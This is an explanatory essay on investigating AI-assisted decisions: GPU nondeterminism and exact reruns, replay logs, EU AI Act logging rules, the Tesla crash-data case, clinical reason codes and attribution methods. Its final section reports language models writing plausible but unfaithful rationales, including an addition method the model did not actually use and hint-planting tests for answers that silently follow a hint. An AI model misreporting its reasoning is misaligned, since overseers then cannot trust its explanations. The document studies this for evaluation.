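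The order of the additions depends mainly on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has cores to spare, so it splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, it gives whole sums to each core, which adds a + b + c + d from left to right. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on one GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

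Other people's requests can therefore affect how one patient's result is rounded, even though no information passes between the requests. A record of this patient alone does not include the batch size, and an ordinary log probably doesn't either.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. With the 16-bit numbers that these models commonly use, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three of the 30 problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, both differences disappeared on that competition, and only small ones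 remained on other tests.

### Long texts and single scores

A single changed token can make two long texts diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. In most of the cases they display, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, usually almost no tokens matched at the same position, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. The new text may still mean the same thing. But if a model's summary of an emergency call left out the caller's chest pain, a rerun that includes it doesn't prove that the dispatcher saw it.

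A risk score is a single number, so there is no next token for rounding to change. How far rounding can move the score depends mostly on how many digits the computer keeps. Cooper and colleagues measured how much changing the GPU shifted the gap between a language model's top two candidates for the next token, on the logarithmic scale used to compare them. The median shift was 0.063 with 16-bit numbers. When the calculations used 32-bit numbers, the shift between two of the GPU types was 0.000018.

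For a score with two possible outcomes, the matching quantity is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Applying those shifts to the invented patient gives a rough idea of the scale:

| | Change in log-odds | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, 32-bit | 0.000018 | 0.180003 |
| Typical shift, 16-bit | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Needed to trigger an alert | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Needed for the rerun result imagined earlier | 0.31 | 0.23 |

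Even the 16-bit shift would not have triggered the alert. The figures come from language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a ward model is far smaller and adds up fewer numbers, so its score would probably move less. If the rerun gives 0.23, the panel should check for a different input or model version before attributing the change to rounding. Rounding can affect whether an alert is triggered only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold, which is one reason to store more than two decimal places.

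The exception is a hospital that uses a large language model's token probabilities as its score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs diverged at a point where the probability of the word "have" was 43.9% in one run and 46.7% in the other. The example was meant to illustrate divergence, so it isn't typical, but a shift of that size would lift a score of 0.18 above the threshold.

### Making reruns exact

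Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the GPU add numbers in the same order however many requests there are. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without it and 55 seconds with it, which fell to 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component.

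Later measurements of how much reproducibility slows a system vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its own reproducible system adds only about 1.8% to the response time. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition cut the rate at which a server could produce tokens by up to 74%, and Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 56%. The figures are hard to compare because the systems ran different models and workloads, and each paper was also presenting its own method. Still, the range suggests that a provider who says exact reruns are too expensive may be describing only one implementation.

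Other methods make a run repeatable with less loss of speed. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt separately, then keep the batch size constant by adding dummy entries while the model writes its answer. This produced between 15% and 324% more output than fixing the order of addition. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly as usual, then check it in blocks of fixed size and return to the last matching token if they find a difference. In their tests, the server never had to go back for more than half of the requests. The check can also be limited to requests that need it, so a hospital could use it for clinical advice but not for letters about parking.

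A panel needs more evidence than a setting labelled "deterministic" to conclude that a result is reproducible. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Three of the four configurations they tried gave identical numbers in every comparison with one model, but all four failed some comparisons of every type with another, including those that varied only the batch. These tests compare the model's raw numbers, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the text. They also built a replacement with a computer-checked proof of reproducibility. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes.

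None of this covers a change of hardware, and a panel that meets two years later may well have to use a different GPU. To address this, Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32. Cooper and colleagues tested this method on three generations of GPU. It reduced the share of problems that got a different answer on at least one GPU from between 31% and 100% to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' own method also fixes the order of addition in the largest calculations. It reduced the highest share to 0.08%, a single problem, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method.

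Most of this is unnecessary for a ward model. Batching saves money when thousands of people use a large model at once. A hospital that uses a small network to score a few hundred patients an hour can probably score each one separately in 32-bit arithmetic and keep a machine of the same type for reviews.

### Replaying a run

A replay uses the recorded outputs instead of running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a replay system for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The system stores every response from the model and the tools. To replay a run, it reruns the surrounding software and supplies the stored responses wherever that software would have called the model. The replay stops at the first point where the software behaves differently from the original run.

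This lets a panel go through what happened step by step, even if the provider has withdrawn the model. It cannot show whether the model would give the same advice again, because it does not involve running the model.

When auditors rerun an agent, they also have to decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian ran one model three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human only in the first. A log of decisions alone would not show this difference, which in a hospital could mean that a doctor was never called.

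A panel that reruns a language model three times and gets the same answer each time learns little about rare failures. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three reruns will all agree about 73% of the time, and eight reruns about 43% of the time.

### What each party can find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access, and illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm advises clients using another company's language model, which begins to recommend a fraudulent product. The provider has the model and its training data. It can trace the behaviour to manipulated training examples with fairly high confidence, although such methods are approximate and do not prove a cause. The firm has its logs, the instructions it gave the model and the documents the model consulted. It can show that a suspicious document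 does not reproduce the problem by itself, but it can't look inside the model. A regulator starts with only the harmful advice and whatever the others hand over. It can establish a pattern, but the provider has updated the model by the time it investigates.

The regulator's problem would be smaller with a reliable way to tie an output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and say that it does not yet exist as a standard tool. A version name such as "2.1" isn't enough, since a provider can change the model behind the name. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines could record a hash of the model file with each output, which would identify the model but not the settings or documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their proposed framework on real investigations.

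In the ward case, the company could rerun the 02:00 score and examine the network, but it may not know what the nurse saw or whether a monitor had come loose. The hospital knows those things but may have no copy of the model. A coroner needs evidence from both. The evidence about the nurse is much easier to get because it is in the hospital's own systems, so investigators who stop when evidence becomes difficult to get will tend to examine the nurse's actions but not the model.

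The provider may also lack part of the evidence. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a system that screens job applicants using another company's language model. Under EU law, the firm that builds the screening system has to show that it complies, but depends on the model's maker for much of the technical information. A company that sells a hospital a note-writing tool built on someone else's model is in the same position.

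### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. These duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

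Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for systems that score patients. The provider has to work out which events are relevant, and two providers could reasonably disagree about whether to store what was on the screen.

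*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs are not enough to comply with the article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. A log may show that a nurse clicked "confirm" at 02:06 but omit that the hospital had told nurses to confirm every routine recommendation within ten minutes.

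*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control. Their minimum is also six months unless other laws say otherwise, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP adds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

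The words "under their control" are a problem if the model runs on the provider's servers, because the hospital may then control hardly any of the logs. It needs a contract that gives it access after an incident. Six months is also short, because families often take longer than that to bring a claim, and a hospital that hasn't recognised a death as a possible model failure has no particular reason to keep the logs for longer.

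Aviation follows its own rules, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for aircraft systems to aviation law. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal builds on a 2024 EASA concept paper, which asks those seeking approval for a system to record the operational data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user, and to provide a way to retrieve them. The data serve both routine safety monitoring and accident investigation. This is stricter than a general duty to log events, because the records must be sufficient to explain what the system did.

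### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A log is of little use to an investigator who does not know it exists. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

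The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data the car had collected around the moment of impact, and for years Tesla said it did not have it. An expert for the plaintiffs then examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found that the car had put together a file of crash data, sent it to Tesla within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence. Tesla denied doing so deliberately, and its lawyer told the jury that it had handled the matter clumsily.

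In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The car had recorded the crash and transmitted the data as designed, so the failure was in access to the data. The plaintiffs succeeded because a trace of the file had survived somewhere Tesla did not control, which is also the reason for depositing hashes with an outside party. The case took more than six years from crash to verdict, about 12 times the minimum retention period in the AI Act.

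The recovered data did not settle why the crash happened. The two sides could agree on the car's speed and accelerator position and still disagree about whether Autopilot should have warned the driver, or whether Tesla should have allowed drivers to use it on that road.

### Testing with altered inputs

A good record also lets a panel ask what would have happened under different conditions. Nakajima's system can copy a run up to any step, change a setting and continue from there, with new responses from the model needed only after that step.

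On the ward, the model used a temperature of 37.0 from 20:00. Suppose a nurse measured 38.6 at 02:30. If the panel reruns the 02:00 score with 38.6 and gets 0.24, a fresh reading might well have triggered an alert. The hospital can act on this straight away, for example by having the system flag any reading more than two hours old.

The panel still does not know why the model gave such a low score to a patient whose breathing and blood pressure were getting worse. The panel can alter those readings too, but changing them one at a time can hide what each contributed, as it did with the film recommender. Changing several together may create a patient unlike any in the training data, and the model's score for that patient may have little bearing on how it scored the real one. The record does not contain the reason for the score because the model never produced one, so the panel has to infer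 it from tests like these.

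## Reason codes: naming the inputs behind a score

Many scoring systems come with software that estimates how much each input contributed to a score. The software then prints the largest contributors as short standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "breathing rate" or "length of residence". American lenders have had to give reasons of this kind since the 1970s, and some hospital systems now show a similar list beside a patient's risk score.

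### Notices of adverse action

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act so that people refused credit could find out why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender that turns down a completed application to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant missed the required score or that the refusal followed internal policy isn't specific enough.

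The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, who may not learn whether the car was too old or too new. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

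Lenders often buy a credit score from another company, and a separate law requires them to tell applicants the key factors behind it. According to the commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain why the lender refused credit. A hospital could usefully make the same distinction between the reasons for a patient's score of 0.18 and its own reasons for leaving the patient on routine observation.

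These duties have survived two rounds of deregulation. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons did not fit the case. The agency withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the rule applies to AI, but the rule still requires accurate and specific reasons.

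The agency then amended the same regulation in April 2026. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* lists changes concerning unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect in July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Neither source lists a change to the notices.

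From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require organisations in other fields, including health care, to notify a person within 30 days of making a decision against them if an automated system materially influenced it. The notice must describe the decision and the system's part in it. It need not list the "principal factors", but these must be available to the person who carries out a human review of the decision. A court might have to decide whether keeping a patient on routine observation counts as restricting that patient's care.

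### Reading reasons off a points table

The credit commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a points-based score. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
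|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Age of automobile | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 79 |

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's two largest shortfalls as its reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, these are 7 points on length of residence and 4 on payment history. Compared with all applicants, they are 13 points on payment history and 10 on existing debts, so the notice would no longer mention length of residence.

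Both notices would comply, even though they differ and anyone can check every number in the table. The reasons for a refusal depend on whom someone chooses to compare the applicant with. An applicant who wants to pass next time would probably learn more from the comparison with people who barely passed.

### From readings to phrases

A sequence model has no points to read off, so the software instead calculates an attribution for each input, a number meant to measure how much that input contributed to the output. It then adds up each variable's attributions over time, ranks the totals and translates the highest into phrases.

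The invented patient scored 0.18. Suppose the software compares this patient with a reference patient who has average readings for the ward and would score 0.06. It then has to divide the 0.12 difference among the readings, and might do so like this.

| Variable | 00:00 | 01:00 | 02:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Blood pressure | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
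| Pulse | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Temperature | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The codes would be "breathing rate", "blood pressure" and "pulse", in that order. Something is lost at every step.

Attribution gives each reading its own number, so it doesn't show how readings combined to affect the score. A breathing rate of 22 might matter only because blood pressure was falling at the same time, but the table has no entry for the combination.

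Adding up each input's contributions over time removes information about when they occurred. The largest number in the table is for the 02:00 blood pressure, but the healthier reading at midnight cancels more than half of it, so blood pressure ranks well below breathing rate. A doctor would want to know that the pressure was falling, but the total doesn't show this, because a patient whose blood pressure had been slightly low all night could have the same total.

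A ranked list of inputs doesn't show the size of each contribution, and it usually leaves out inputs that lowered the score. Here the list includes pulse, which raised the score by 0.03, but not temperature, which lowered it by 0.03. If temperature's contribution could simply be removed, the score would be 0.21, just above the alert threshold of 0.20. When an alert is missed, the most important variable may therefore be one that the list omits.

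Translation removes the readings themselves. The phrase "temperature" would not reveal that the system was using a six-hour-old value.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the standard formula, which is equivalent to

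$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[f(B \text{ and } i) - f(B)\right]$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all $n!$ orders in which they can be added one at a time. For each order, $B$ is the set of inputs added before input $i$, and $f(B)$ is the score when only the inputs in $B$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the score when $i$ is added, taken over all $n!$ orders.

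The 12 readings in the table above can be present or absent in 4,096 combinations. A week of intensive-care data has far too many combinations to try, so the widely used SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of them. A network also usually can't run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute another number, such as the reference patient's reading.

Integrated gradients follow a different procedure. The formula is

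$A_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i(r + t(x - r))\,dt$

where $x$ holds the patient's readings, $r$ holds the reference patient's, and $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the score to reading $i$ (the partial derivative of $f$). As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the software moves all the readings together from the reference values to the real ones, and measures this sensitivity along the way. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in that reading. Fan and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps.

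With either method, the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness. Each attribution still depends on the reference patient. If the reference patient's temperature were exactly 37.0, like the invented patient's, the factor $(x_i - r_i)$ would be zero, and temperature would get an attribution of zero no matter how much a normal temperature lowered the score.

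### Two alarms with the same attributions

One alarm might sound only if two warning signs, A and B, are both present, and another might sound if either is present. In the table, 1 means the alarm sounds.

| Signs present | Alarm that needs both | Alarm that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a patient has both signs, so both alarms sound. The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each input's attribution is its average effect on the output across them. For the alarm that needs both signs, adding A first changes nothing and adding it after B changes the output from 0 to 1, so the average is one half. For the alarm that needs either sign, adding A first changes the output from 0 to 1 and adding it after B changes nothing, so the average is also one half. The same holds for B, so A and B each have an attribution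 of one half for both alarms.

Integrated gradients give the same result. The method requires a smooth function, so let $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to 1, and let $ab$ represent the alarm that needs both signs and $a + b - ab$ the alarm that needs either. On the straight path from neither sign to both, where $a = b = t$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $t$ for the first alarm and $1 - t$ for the second. Both derivatives average one half over the path, so $a$ receives the same attribution for either alarm.

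But if sign A is removed, the alarm that needs both signs goes silent, while the alarm that needs only one still sounds. Both alarms give the same reason codes, "A, B", so the codes don't show what would have prevented the output. A borrower refused for "payment history" and "existing debts" might pay off the debts and be refused again, because either problem was enough for a refusal.

One more number would distinguish the alarms. It equals the output with both signs, minus the outputs with A alone and with B alone, plus the output with neither. It is +1 for the alarm that needs both signs and −1 for the other. Researchers have developed such interaction measures for real models, but 12 readings already form 66 pairs, too many to convey in four short phrases.

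### Tests on three hospital tasks

An attribution may still be useful if it picks out inputs that the model relied on. Fan and colleagues tested whether attributions do this, using hospital records from the public MIMIC-IV database. The three tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer.

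The researchers scored each attribution method by deleting inputs. If a method ranks inputs correctly, deleting the ones it ranks as important should lower the predicted probability a lot, and deleting the ones it ranks as unimportant should lower it very little. For example, if the first deletion lowers the probability by 0.50 and the second lowers it by 0.05, the combined score is 0.50 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475. As a check, they also scored attributions chosen at random.

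| Method | How it works | Beat random attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Follows the path from a reference patient | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values by sampling | 9 of 9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights attention by its effect on the output | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | Corrects gradients for side effects of attention | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares each unit's activity with a reference, layer by layer | 6 of 9 |
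| LIME | Fits a simple linear formula to outputs near this patient's | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention has only six results because it needs a model with attention. On three of the nine combinations, a list of reasons from LIME or DeepLIFT was less faithful than a list chosen at random. These losses should worry anyone buying a system that displays reasons, because nobody could have detected them by looking at the screen. All three of DeepLIFT's losses were on models with attention.

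Beating random attributions is limited evidence for a method. Each result is an overall comparison on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, so the method may have done worse than random for some patients. Deleting readings, like altering several at once, can also produce patient records unlike any in the training data.

SHAP was reliable but slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that it would need 300 hours to explain all 137,778 predictions in the mortality task, compared with 64 hours for LIME, and they recommend against both for deep clinical models. That seems right for a hospital looking for patterns across all its patients. But 300 hours is about eight seconds per prediction, so a panel investigating one death could easily use SHAP.

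### Whether attention is an explanation

In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, challenged the use of attention weights as attributions. The weights look ready-made for this use because they are already inside the model and add up to 1. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks that included sorting film reviews and hospital notes. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and the researchers could often shuffle them, or find very different ones, with little change to the prediction.

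Later that year Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other numbers, so replacing the weights afterwards creates a model that training would not have produced. They trained new models to make similar predictions with different weights, and found this harder on some tasks than the original experiment suggested. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only valid one.

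That last point may satisfy a researcher who wants a plausible account of a model. It is less useful to a review panel, which needs to know what caused a particular score and would have a problem if two experts presented different weights with equal confidence.

The results from Fan and colleagues suggest a solution, but they don't vindicate the raw weights, which were not part of the comparison. The method they tested, published by Hila Chefer and colleagues in 2021, multiplies each weight by a gradient that measures how much the output would change if the weight changed. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.006, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the position with the smaller weight counts for more.

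This method beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and each of the other methods in at least five. It was about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients. The exception was a transformer that predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, compared with 59% for StageNet. So attention can help identify the inputs that matter, as long as the method also accounts for what the rest of the network does with them.

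Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention to recurrent models to make them easier to explain, and report that this does not reduce performance. That is roughly true for their mortality and length-of-stay tasks, but for diabetic ketoacidosis the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.17 to 0.06. F1 depends on the alarm threshold, and a threshold-independent measure barely changed. A hospital should still check for a drop in performance before adding attention.

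### Readings five minutes apart

Models that score patients through the night raise a further problem, because each score comes with a new set of attributions. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied a small transformer that predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. It uses 231 variables and makes a prediction every five minutes for up to a week. A full week has 2,016 predictions and 231 × 2,016 = 465,696 input values, and each prediction can have an attribution for every value.

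The researchers applied 14 attribution methods. For nine of them, they compared the attributions for consecutive predictions made while a patient was already in circulatory failure. The attributions changed sharply within five minutes, though the patient's condition probably had not. A nurse who saw "blood pressure" as the main reason at 02:00 and "lactate" at 02:05 could reasonably wonder what had changed.

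This evidence comes from only two patients, and the researchers judged the results by looking at charts. They chose patients with a full week of data and more than one period of failure, so it is unknown how often such jumps occur in general. A jump may also be correct. If the network switched from relying on one reading to another while the patient was stable, a faithful attribution should change too.

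Less excusably, several methods that delete or shuffle readings gave weight to readings taken after the prediction, which the model could not have used. A panel can check any list of reasons for this error. For example, an explanation of the 02:00 score is wrong if it gives weight to a 02:30 temperature.

SHAP-type and gradient methods tended to put nearly all the weight on the latest reading. The researchers also found no clear rule for combining attributions from successive predictions. Averaging them or using a moving window are both options, and the choice might change which variable ranks first. The invented table above uses a simple sum for this step.

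Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn which parts of a record to mask. These gave smoother results and often highlighted readings taken before the failure began. But at least one of them explicitly rewards smoothness when choosing its mask, so a smooth result partly reflects the method's design and doesn't show that the network relied on those readings. The researchers intend the methods for people developing models, not for advice at the bedside.

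### An impossibility theorem

Better software will not remove every problem with attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem has two conditions on the method and one on the models:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score.
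- The method is linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that it contains enough differently shaped functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The result applies to attempts to learn how a score responds to small input changes, detect whether a model relies on something irrelevant, and tell people what to change to get a different decision.

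For example, suppose a model uses only breathing rate, and its score is 0.06 at the reference rate of 16 and 0.18 at this patient's rate of 22. Completeness requires the attribution to be +0.12. The score might rise steadily and reach 0.22 at a rate of 24, which would trigger an alert, or it might peak at a rate of 20 and fall to only 0.14 at 24. The attribution is +0.12 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether faster breathing would have triggered the alert. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

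The theorem is compatible with the hospital tests, in which SHAP and integrated gradients always beat random attributions. Those tests measured the average effect of deleting inputs to particular trained models. The theorem shows that a user can't rely on the methods' scores to predict how an arbitrary network will respond to a specific change. It doesn't show that the methods fail on every network, and it doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, though those may have other faults.

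As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, rerunning the 02:00 score with a temperature of 38.6 would show whether a fresh reading would have triggered an alert. This takes a single run and is more direct and reliable than using an attribution.

### Codes that operators enter

People produce reason codes too. Many hospital systems, for example, require a doctor who dismisses a drug warning to select a reason from a list. Under the credit commentary, if an applicant passes a lender's scoring stage and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from what that person reviewed.

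In 2019 Adam Wright and colleagues compared the reasons available for overriding warnings about drug interactions at ten US sites. They found 177 different reasons, some of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. Each site offered between 3 and 100. Three types of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

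"Will monitor" is a promise, and the code can't show whether the doctor kept it, so a panel has to look for the blood tests that should have followed. The other two common reasons are judgements, which the panel can check against the patient's notes.

Studies differ widely on whether the notes support these decisions. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about half of medication warnings in outpatient care. They checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts and judged about 53% appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies. Stephen Persell and colleagues (2010) had doctors review the medical reasons that their peers at a Chicago practice had entered for not following a quality guideline. The reviewers judged about 94% of the reasons appropriate.

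The two studies looked at different kinds of decision, so they don't establish a general accuracy rate for override codes. Both mainly assessed whether the decision was medically sound, rather than whether the code gave the doctor's real reason. A doctor may make a sensible decision but click the nearest option to close the window. Researchers can check the decision against the chart afterwards, but they can't easily tell what the doctor was thinking.

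A doctor who rejects a recommendation also has to give a reason, but someone who follows one usually does not. If the invented nurse had called a doctor despite the score of 0.18, the nurse might have had to enter a reason. Because the nurse followed the score, the only record is a confirmation at 02:06.

### Using codes in a review

Reason codes are most useful for finding bad data. A code can direct someone to a reading that is out of date, belongs to another patient or came from a loose sensor, and people can spot these errors without knowing anything about neural networks. If a score's main reason is "blood pressure" and the patient's blood pressure has been normal all day, staff should check the monitor. A code also gives people something specific to contest. For example, a borrower refused a loan for "delinquent credit obligations" can show that the debt belongs to someone else.

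Both uses depend on the code being faithful. If the software names the wrong input, staff may check a working monitor and miss the broken one. An operator may also trust wrong advice more because it comes with a reason. Before they put reasons on a screen, hospitals should therefore ask the provider for deletion tests on the model they are buying, with random attributions as a comparison.

In the ward case no alert fired, so the system would normally have issued no code. The panel can still ask the company to calculate attributions from the recorded input, but it needs to choose the comparison carefully. It could compare the patient with others whose scores only just triggered an alert, which is the obvious equivalent of the credit commentary's comparison with people who just passed.

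Suppose those patients had an average temperature of 38.2. The invented patient's 37.0 might then be the main reason for the lower score, whereas the earlier list of codes left temperature out. Someone would look up the reading and see that it was six hours old. The panel would have found a probable fault, which it could confirm with a rerun. It would still not know whether the network was right to let a normal temperature offset a falling blood pressure. To find out who had decided that a six-hour-old reading was good enough, it would have to ask the hospital and the company.

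## When a language model explains itself

Reason codes come from separate software, but a language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences. Suppose the hospital in the invented case had used a language model, and at 02:00 it had displayed this: "Breathing rate slightly raised but steady. Temperature normal, no sign of infection. Continue routine observation." This is a written rationale, an explanation produced by the same model as the answer. It is easier to read than a list of reason codes, and a review panel would probably look at it first.

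### How a model writes its reasons

A language model generates a rationale one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in this process checks the rationale against the computation that produced the recommendation.

If the model gives its answer first, the rationale can't have influenced the answer. The model is producing reasons to fit an answer it has already given. If the rationale comes first, as a chain of thought, it becomes part of the context from which the model computes the answer, so it can influence the answer. But the model can still draw on the patient's record directly through attention, and may reach its answer without using the rationale.

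Many recent models write a long "thinking" text before giving the user a shorter answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. Young (2026) explains in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that such rewards put no direct pressure on the model to keep its reasoning legible or accurate.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the circuit-tracing work of Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

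That explanation is plausible, meaning it convinces a reader, but it is not faithful. Barez and colleagues require that the steps in a faithful rationale matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that no critical cause is missing, though the rationale need not list every calculation. They imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies the cyclist as a road sign and reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the report would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

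Researchers often overlook this distinction. In a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, Barez and colleagues found that 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI relied on rationales to interpret the model.

A correct answer doesn't show that the rationale is faithful either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between correctness and faithfulness on mathematical and multi-step questions. Unfaithful rationales were more common when the model was uncertain of its answer.

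### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what caused an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the rationale mentions it. The test has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
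4. Check whether the rationale mentions the hint as a reason.

If 100 answers change after a hint is added and 40 of the rationales mention the hint, the rate is 40%. An answer might also change to the hinted one by chance. To make this less likely, *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

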